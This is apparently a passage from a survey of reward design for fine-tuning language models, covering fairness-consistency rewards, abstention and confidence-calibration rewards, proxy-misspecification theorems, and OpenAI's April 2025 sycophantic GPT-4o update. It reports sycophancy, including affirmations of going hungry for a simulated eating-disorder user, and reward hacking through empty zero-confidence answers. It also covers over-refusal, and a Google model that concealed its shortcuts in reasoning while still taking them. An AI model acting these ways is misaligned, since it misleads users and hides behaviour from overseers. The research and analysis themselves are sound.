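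The share of bias questions is still only a nominal weight, because a question provides a signal only when the model's sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. Pan and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt. If the model answers bias questions correctly 90% of the time and reasoning problems half the time, 41% of the bias questions and 94% of the reasoning problems provide a signal. Bias questions that make up 20% of the total are then only about 10% of the useful ones, and that share shrinks further as the model learns to answer them.

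The exact mix that works best is uncertain. Replacing the first 5% of the reasoning problems with bias questions lowered the MATH score by 4 points, more than a fifth of the drop from replacing all of them. Less practice alone is unlikely to explain this, so either the bias questions interfere with mathematical reasoning or the results are noisy. The BBQ score is also slightly lower at 40% than at 20%. A vision-language model had the same small dip on a different bias test, so the dip is a little less likely to be due to chance. Both models were trained and tested on questions from the same bias datasets, so part of the gain may come from learning the question format.

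### Paying for agreement between answers

A consistency reward compares answers with one another, so it needs no classifier for prejudice and often no correct answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, applies this to systems that look up documents before they answer. Customers who ask "How do I close my savings account?" in different words should get the same instructions. The method, called Con-RAG, writes each question in six ways and samples four answers to each version. An answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers to the other versions. Con-RAG measures similarity by the overlap in words and, to save computing time, estimates the average from a sample of three.

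For questions with a known answer, the researchers could add a term for accuracy with equal weight. This table shows a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on trivia questions. A language model judged whether answers to different wordings gave the same information:

| Reward | Accuracy | Same information |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
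| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

The two objectives reinforced each other here, and training on agreement alone raised accuracy by almost ten points. This can happen even in a simple case where two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so that an answer's reward is the share of other answers that match it. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer then gets an average reward of 0.4 and each wrong one 0.1, so training favours the right answer even though the model is usually wrong.

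Rewarding agreement among a model's answers strengthens whichever answer it already gives most often. If the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30%, the wrong answer earns more reward, and training makes the model consistently wrong. This is a particular problem for bias, because a model that repeats the same stereotype however the question is worded already earns the full reward.

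The Con-RAG paper acknowledges that its method can produce consistent errors, but argues that these are better than contradictory ones. That may be true for a bank that must treat all customers alike. However, a user who asks twice and gets different answers knows that something is wrong.

### Making agreement depend on a good answer

An accuracy term usually corrects this. In the example with the popular wrong answer, adding 1 point for accuracy gives the right answer 1.3 and the wrong one 0.5. But if every rollout for a prompt is wrong, the accuracy term is the same for all of them, and only agreement affects the update. Training then still strengthens the most common mistake.

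The weights matter too. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains models to choose the same answer when the options appear in a different order. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, its reward for a comparison between two options is

(+1 if correct, −1 if wrong) + λ × (+1 if the paired answers agree, −1 if they differ)

A wrong answer that matches the other answer in its pair gets a reward of −1 + λ, and a right answer that doesn't match gets 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the wrong answer therefore gets the higher reward.

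A conditioned reward avoids both problems by rewarding consistency only when the answer is correct. *LANG* (2026) uses the strictest form for multilingual reasoning, where consistency means reasoning and answering in the language of the question. The reward is 1 if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. A group of answers that are consistent but wrong gets only zeros and has no effect on training. But a correct answer in the wrong language also gets 0, so the policy can't learn from partial success.

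A consistency reward can be conditional on safety instead. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *DeShortcut-Align* that some safety-trained reasoning models rely on the standard formatting around a user's message and become less safe without it. Their consistency term trains the model to give the same answer when that formatting is hidden, but it applies only to rollouts whose safety score passes a threshold. Without the threshold, it would reinforce unsafe answers too.

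With a threshold for safety alone, the model could still refuse harmless requests. In the researchers' ordinary safety training, the reward was near its maximum from about step 40, but refusals of harmless requests kept rising until about step 100. They therefore added harmless questions with the same alarming words as harmful ones, and penalized the model for refusing to answer the harmless questions. The full method reduced over-refusal by more than 58%.

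Vague answers are harder to exclude. "It depends on your circumstances, so consult a professional" would be consistent across all wordings of a question and would pass a bias classifier. A correctness check excludes such answers to factual questions, but open questions often have no single correct answer. For these, Con-RAG rewarded only agreement between answers and used a small KL penalty (β = 0.05) to keep the model from drifting towards stock phrases.

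The training seems to have worked on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations, a language model judged 78% of answers correct, compared with 74% before training, and consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy fell from 61% to 59%, while consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. A model that had learned stock answers on one dataset should do badly on the other. When the researchers trained on one and tested on the other, accuracy was unchanged on ELI5 and fell to 57% on Natural Questions. Nearly all the accuracy figures in the main comparisons are whole percentages, which suggests test sets of about 100 questions, so differences of two to four points could easily be due to chance.

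### The same advice for different users

The same idea applies to prompts that differ only in a protected attribute. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. Their reward uses an answer's entropy as a measure of how much information it contains. Entropy is high when the text uses many different symbols about equally often. One term rewards high entropy, and the other rewards similar entropy in the answers to the two versions.

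For job questions, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. The original gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and neither was the gap for investment questions. Of the 51 individual questions in the paper's tables, 3 showed a significant difference before training and 2 after. Chance alone would produce two or three, so there may have been no real gap before training.

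Entropy is also a poor way to compare advice. "Take the first job, not the second" and "Take the second job, not the first" contain the same words and therefore have the same entropy. A model could give men and women opposite recommendations and still get the highest score for consistency.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta compared answers by their reward-model scores instead. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 1,737 pairs for which both people should get the same advice.

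When given the same answer under both versions of a prompt, the reward model scored it higher under the white version 69% of the time and under the male version 74% of the time, by an average of 0.24 points in both cases. GRPO cancels this constant advantage. But answers written for a white user scored 0.33 points higher under the white version than under the black version, while answers written for a black user scored 0.15 points higher. Half the difference, 0.09 points, is in effect a bonus for tailoring the answer to the user's race. The corresponding bonus for gender was 0.15 points. GRPO doesn't cancel these bonuses, so it trains the policy to answer users differently depending on their race and gender.

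To counter this, Demir and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the average rewards for the two versions, μ and μ′. Its gradient turns a gap between groups into a reward for each single answer. For the first version of the prompt, the training reward is roughly

(r − μ) / std(r) − α × (μ − μ′) × (r − μ)

and for the second version the sign of the correction is reversed. They set α to 0.1. Suppose the first version's average is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 2. An answer that beats its own average by 2 points would normally get +1. It now gets +0.8 under the first version and +1.2 under the second, so the model learns more slowly for the better-served user and faster for the other. With these numbers, the gap would have to exceed 5 points before training began to make the better-served user's answers worse.

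Scores under different prompts are not on a common scale, so the 0.24-point preference for white and male prompts could look like a difference in quality. The final version of the method therefore swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the answers and scores the original and swapped answers under the same prompt.

The starting model had learned from conversations that never mention people, and it was even-handed but not very helpful. Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest ratings for equal treatment in free-form answers. The final version of the method had the highest ratings for equal treatment and reached a similar reward. However, all the methods only slowed the growth of the differences.

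Two simpler methods failed. The first made the model's next-word probabilities similar under both prompts. It worked well on yes-or-no tests, but in longer answers the model still inserted remarks about the user's race or sex. The second averaged an answer's scores under both prompts. This doesn't penalize a difference between the scores, so 10 and 2 earn a higher reward than 5 and 5. The model trained this way added paragraphs of unrequested commentary on demographics, perhaps because they scored well under both prompts.

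Three AI judges rated the free-form answers. Each judge was given only one answer at a time, so the judges estimated, without comparing the two answers, whether the other user would have received the same advice.

Giving both prompts in a pair the same answer is also sometimes wrong. In 379 of the pairs, the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, as in a request for notable female or male filmmakers or a question about some health risks. In another 466, either the same answer or different answers would be reasonable. When Demir and colleagues trained on all three kinds of pair but applied the consistency correction only to those that should get equal answers, the answers that should differ kept their quality. Someone still has to sort the prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels rest on contestable judgements.

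### Choosing the trade-off in advance

Pan and colleagues found their preferred balance by training a model for each mix and comparing the results. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, let the developer set the balance beforehand as a target ratio between the losses for unfairness and inaccuracy. Their method, CPT, first reduces whichever loss is too high for the ratio. It then looks for updates that lower both losses while staying close to the ratio, much as MGDA does for several objectives. Because a small batch may contain no one from a particular group, CPT averages the gradients over many batches.

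CPT uses supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and the models sort texts into categories instead of writing answers. One task was to detect toxic comments. The gap below adds up how far each racial group's true-positive and false-positive rates are from the overall rates, so lower is fairer:

| Target ratio (unfairness : inaccuracy) | Weighted sum, accuracy | Weighted sum, gap | CPT, accuracy | CPT, gap |
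|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 74.83% | 7.40 | 73.20% | 7.86 |
| 1 : 1 | 74.35% | 5.86 | 72.09% | 3.47 |
| 1 : 2 | 74.05% | 5.14 | 70.78% | 2.58 |
| 1 : 3 | 50.80% | 0.11 | 69.80% | 2.55 |

With the weighted sum, results barely changed across the first three settings and then collapsed to near-random guessing, which is fair only because the model no longer gives useful answers. CPT reached outcomes in between, with gaps of about 2.5 to 3.5 and accuracy 2 to 5 points lower. A developer who wants such a balance might never find it by adjusting weights.

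CPT did less well at sorting short biographies into five medical occupations, where the gap was between women and men. The weighted sum had an accuracy of 90.63% and a gap of 7.38 at its strongest fairness setting. Four of CPT's six settings were worse than this on both measures. CPT reached a gap of 4.25 at one setting, lower than any the weighted sum achieved, but its accuracy at that setting was only 75.78%.

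The target ratio is also hard to interpret, because it relates two training losses rather than the accuracy and group gap that a developer cares about. Du and colleagues tested CPT only on classifiers. Using it in reinforcement fine-tuning would require turning the group gap into rewards for individual answers, and the correction that Demir and colleagues derived suggests one way to do this.

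## Correct answers and honest doubt: a value the usual reward leaves out

Many of the rewards in earlier sections relied on an answer checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a confident wrong answer, so the reward does not encourage admitting doubt. Developers can change this by penalizing wrong answers, or by having the model state how likely its answer is to be right and also rewarding the accuracy of that estimate.

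### Why guessing always pays

If an answer is right with probability p, guessing earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and declining to answer earns 0. Guessing therefore never does worse than declining, and it does better whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why models go on inventing facts after fine-tuning. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

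When the reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, GRPO trains the model against admitting ignorance. If one of four rollouts is right, one is "I don't know" and two are wrong, the last three get the same negative advantage, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. If no rollout is right, all the advantages are zero, so "I don't know" can never get a positive advantage.

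Most public tests, like the usual reward, give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. Writing in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again argued that such scoring encourages models to hallucinate (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). A developer who changes the training reward to credit honest doubt may therefore see the model's published scores fall.

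### Charging for wrong answers

Now let a wrong answer cost c points, while a right answer still earns 1 and declining earns 0. Answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. To get a threshold t, the developer sets the penalty to c = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their own formula gives 3. They want test instructions to state the threshold, because a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty without that information.

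Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a charge of 1 in training. Their reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared this reward with one that gave −1 to abstentions as well. The table shows averages over CRAG and three other tests, with retrieved documents available to the models:

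| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abstaining counts as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, abstaining counts as wrong | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

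Both models almost stopped abstaining when the reward counted it as an error. Compared with that reward, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by 29 percentage points and its right answers by 8. Of the answers Llama still gave, 70% were right, up from 52%. The model also largely abstained when it should have, declining 84.5% of the time on a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer.

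The paper's headline measure, a "truthfulness" score, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That is simply the average of TruthRL's own reward, so a model trained on this reward ought to do well on it. The same caution applies to a test in which Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of a, answering pays only if p exceeds (1 + a)/2:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
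|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is best, but this depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user. If it is worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The table does show that the reward controls the balance between caution and coverage. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of control across several models and datasets.

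*TIAR* (2026) objects that a fixed threshold of 50% ignores how difficult the questions are, and varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate, p. This reward is the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain forgone, or 1 − 2p, while answering earns 2p − 1. Abstaining is therefore still better only when p is below 50%, so the change strengthens the incentives on either side of the threshold without moving it.

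### When the model stops answering

An ideally rational model would follow the threshold, but training may not produce that behavior. *KARL* (2026) reports that the +1/0/−1 reward can lead a model to abstain on nearly everything early in training. When a prompt's rollouts include only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always get a positive advantage, and these groups dominate what the model learns about abstaining. Once every rollout for a prompt is an abstention, learning stops.

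Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action* why the model may not recover. If the model answers with probability a, both the reward's influence on a and the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model are proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only 0.01 when a is 1%. The KL penalty also has a small upper limit here. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, as in their simulations, never answering gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1 nats. With a β of 0.04, the penalty is 0.085 points, less than a model loses by answering many questions badly.

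One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones, so abstention learned on the hard questions had spread to the easy ones through the shared parameters. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

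GRPO adds a further distortion because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts abstain and one answers. A wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a right answer gets +3.87, so every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. In this situation, a developer who sets the penalty c to 4.5, intending the model to answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, trains it to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

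It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. Che and colleagues made the model start by choosing between a token for answering and a token for refusing, and did not test free-form refusals. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem partly because answering its training questions may have earned more reward on average than refusing. That explanation doesn't fit every case. Without retrieved documents, Qwen got only 35% of CRAG questions right when it answered nearly all of them, yet with TruthRL's reward it still answered about a third of them.

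### Paying for an accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the model answering every question and have it state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, subtracts the squared error of that number, known as the Brier score, from the usual reward:

right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: 0 − q²

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

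p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains q, and it is zero when q = p, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence, 0.40 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%.

An honest model then earns p², which rises with p, so it still gains by finding better answers. It can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and correctly reporting no confidence, because that earns 0, the lowest value p² can take.

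The incentive is weaker on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the reward, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. The ordinary reward increases by 0.10 in both cases. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the confidence term, which keeps some incentive even when the chance of success is close to zero.

This reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose each question appears in many quizzes, each with its own threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that states confidence q must answer in every quiz whose threshold is below q. If a quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² in total and a wrong one loses q², exactly as in RLCR. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for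 confidence calibration* that any such collection of quizzes, whatever the weights, gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

### Why a logarithmic penalty fails

Forecasters often use a logarithmic score instead of the squared error. It also makes honesty the best policy for a given answer. Added to the correctness reward, it gives

right answer: 1 + ln q

wrong answer: ln(1 − q)

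and an honest model earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model therefore earns more by deliberately answering wrong than by trying, unless its chance of being right is above about 65%.

The Brier score has the same flaw if its weight is too high. With a weight of k, an honest model's expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. Near p = 0, this rises with p only if k is at most 1. At k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative for any answer with a chance of being correct between 0 and 50%.

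Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One dataset, adapted from HotpotQA, asks questions about a set of paragraphs from which the researchers had removed two at random, so that some questions lack the evidence needed. The other, DeepMath, contains mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy:

| Confidence penalty | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
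|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The two flawed rewards reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by the largest proportion on the hard questions, where they most favored giving up. Some of the final answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same rewards did little damage on an easier set of mathematics problems, because most answers were likely enough to be right.

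The flaw does not always show up in training. Damani and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the logarithmic penalty still scored 59.5% on HotpotQA, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But in a guessing game they designed to be very uncertain, its accuracy collapsed to 0%, compared with 34.4% for RLCR. A sound reward also does not guarantee good training. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards satisfies all their conditions, but the model trained with it scored only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems, 20 points below a model trained for correctness alone.

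### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, leaving out the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. They trained one set of models on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs and another on mathematics. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. "Other tests" are datasets from outside the training domain:

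| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

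RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the tasks used for training. After training for correctness only, the calibration error was almost exactly what a model would get by always claiming 100% confidence, which is 0.37 for a model that is right 63% of the time.

The fall to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that is right 62% of the time could get a tiny calibration error by stating 62% confidence for every question. Its average squared error would be 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR's stated confidences therefore distinguish good answers from bad ones, but only moderately well. Even so, when the researchers sampled several answers to a question, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave better results than a plain majority vote.

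Training a model only for calibration, using the Brier score, reduced its accuracy to zero because an empty answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, which is TruthRL's reward on a different scale. Accuracy was 62.1%, but the calibration error was 0.31 when they made the model answer everything and state its confidence. With that reward, the model learns only whether its chance of success is above or below 50%.

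On unfamiliar tasks, models trained with RLCR remained overconfident, and their confidences in contradictory answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 100%. The gains also vary by model. On Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Later work builds on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of possible answers. Che and colleagues trained confidence estimates on the same mix of questions that had made their model stop answering, and left the decision to abstain until after training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they read the confidence from the model's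 internal activity instead of having the model state it.

### When leaving out a value is ruinous

Honest doubt is one example of something people value that the reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when such an omission must end badly. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. The attributes draw on shared resources, so the possible states are those that satisfy

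C(attributes) ≤ 0

where C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum. A machine receives a proxy, a goal that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

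The second theorem shows how bad the outcome can be. It assumes that for every level of total value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, however low, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy leads to a total value of u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition on the sets, this harm is no longer guaranteed.

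The proof extends the same idea. Among the possible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can raise the score by moving a little from an omitted attribute to one in the proxy. The states with the best proxy scores must therefore all be worth less than u.

In a small example, two attributes, x and y, both start at 0. Their total value is x + y, and a resource limit requires e^x + e^y ≤ 2. If the reward counts only x, lowering y always lets x rise a little more, but never above ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The total ends at −4.3 if y can fall to −5 and at −49.3 if y can fall to −50, although x gains almost the same amount in both cases.

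One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting levels, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The KL penalty is a crude version of this. Holding only the omitted attributes fixed would require knowing what they are.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that, at each stage, it rewards the attributes that currently provide the most value per unit of resources. In the paper's example of a video or news feed, total value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. At levels of 7, 7, 1 and 1, the total is 16. Another unit of resources then provides seven times as much value in diversity or well-being as in revenue or engagement, so the proxy should switch to those two. The best total is 20, with all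 four at 5. This remedy works only if people can adjust the proxy before the machine has moved far, and if the machine doesn't waste resources. If it could destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

Under the combined method, people reward the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources and hold the others fixed. If the shapes of the functions meet some further conditions, repeating this leads to the best possible state.

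### Why confidence is an easier case

Abstention fits the pessimistic model fairly well. A model that declines a question cannot get it right, so rewarding only right answers should minimize abstention. Llama's abstention rate did fall to 0.1%, and restoring abstention reduced the number of right answers.

Stated confidence does not compete with accuracy in this way, because the error in the confidence in the formula p² − (q − p)² can be zero at any level of accuracy. RLCR's main drawback was longer answers. They averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA questions, compared with 92 after training for correctness only. Leaving out the written analysis of uncertainty cut the average to 113 and kept most of the improvement. When values don't compete for resources, the theorems don't apply, and an unrewarded value can rise or fall, as the covariance law describes.

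RLCR also includes honest doubt in the reward, and it can do so with little extra work because the checker that marks the answer provides everything needed to score the model's confidence. This depends on having answers a checker can mark. A similar term for fair treatment would need a record of what fair treatment was in each case, and improving fairness might reduce something else that people want.

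## Two company training runs in which a reward change had an unintended effect

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with rewards, but OpenAI and Google have each described a training run in which a reward had an unintended effect. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, after adding a reward term based on user feedback. In October 2026, Google described a run in which it had accidentally penalized a model for the content of its reasoning. The model mentioned its shortcuts less often but kept taking them.

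### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

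Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who rate the answers. In this case, the model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test that Bloomberg reported. ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating going hungry at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

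OpenAI explained the failure twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin". The second account, published on 2 May, discussed the training.

According to that account, OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning combines reward signals from many sources. The company chooses them by considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (its published description of how models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had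 weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

The two accounts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs data was. The first describes it as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models' behaviour, and the second as an additional reward signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way, but neither account explains the difference.

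### How harmless changes can add up

The covariance law makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. Suppose that the covariance between flattery and the old reward is −0.06, so training makes answers less flattering, and that three changes shift it by +0.03, +0.02 and +0.02. Any one change leaves the covariance at −0.03 or −0.04, so a test of that change alone would find no rise in flattery. All three together bring it to +0.01, and flattery starts to grow. Changes other than reward terms, such as new training data, can also shift the covariance by altering the prompts and answers that determine it.

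An old reward term can also lose influence even if its assigned weight stays the same. GRPO, for example, normalizes the total reward, so adding an unrelated score that varies just as much cuts the old term's influence on the advantage by about 29%.

But this kind of dilution can't fully explain the flattery, because it shrinks all the old terms by the same factor. If together they had discouraged flattery, they would still have discouraged it, only more weakly. Unless OpenAI also changed the old weights, at least one of the additions must have favoured flattery. User feedback is the obvious candidate, and OpenAI says it can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The company also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

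### User feedback as a reward term

Rewarding answers that users like makes sense because their feedback comes from real conversations, including many on subjects that no answer checker covers. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

But users press the button soon after reading the answer. Someone may approve an answer that praises their business plan and lose money on the plan a year later, and the training signal includes only the approval. The user is also rating an answer that flatters them. A paid annotator comparing two answers about a stranger's plan probably has less reason to prefer the one that praises it.

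The effect is likely to vary by type of prompt. On a mathematics question, a correctness term can separate good rollouts from bad ones, and its scores often match the user's feedback. On a request for personal advice, there may be no correctness term, or it may give every rollout a similar score. User feedback then has more influence on the update, although it is least reliable for these requests. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

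### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The April update generally did well on these tests, including the ones about behaviour. An A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their results with the old model's, also suggested that people liked it.

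The A/B test was not fully independent of the training reward. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to earn users' approval should do well on them. Deng and Ji's fairness score had a similar problem. Averages over users can also hide serious harm to a few of them.

The experienced OpenAI staff who talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks" of each candidate, were more doubtful. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem.

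OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception were used mainly to track progress. Company researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against its testers' vague unease. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

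### What OpenAI changed

In the second account, OpenAI mostly promised changes to testing. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. For some updates, volunteers would try the model early. The company also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, because it had not proactively announced this one.

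According to the first account, OpenAI was refining its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy and changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. The second change addresses the problem more directly than a release test, but it is hard to put into practice because a user's satisfaction after three months depends on hundreds of answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning needs a score for each one. Long-term satisfaction may also be high among people who have come to depend on a flattering model.

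A sycophancy test is easier to add and would probably have caught this update, but it doesn't show how to fix the reward. It also covers only the side effect that OpenAI now knows about, and the next one may be in something nobody measures.

### A penalty on the model's reasoning

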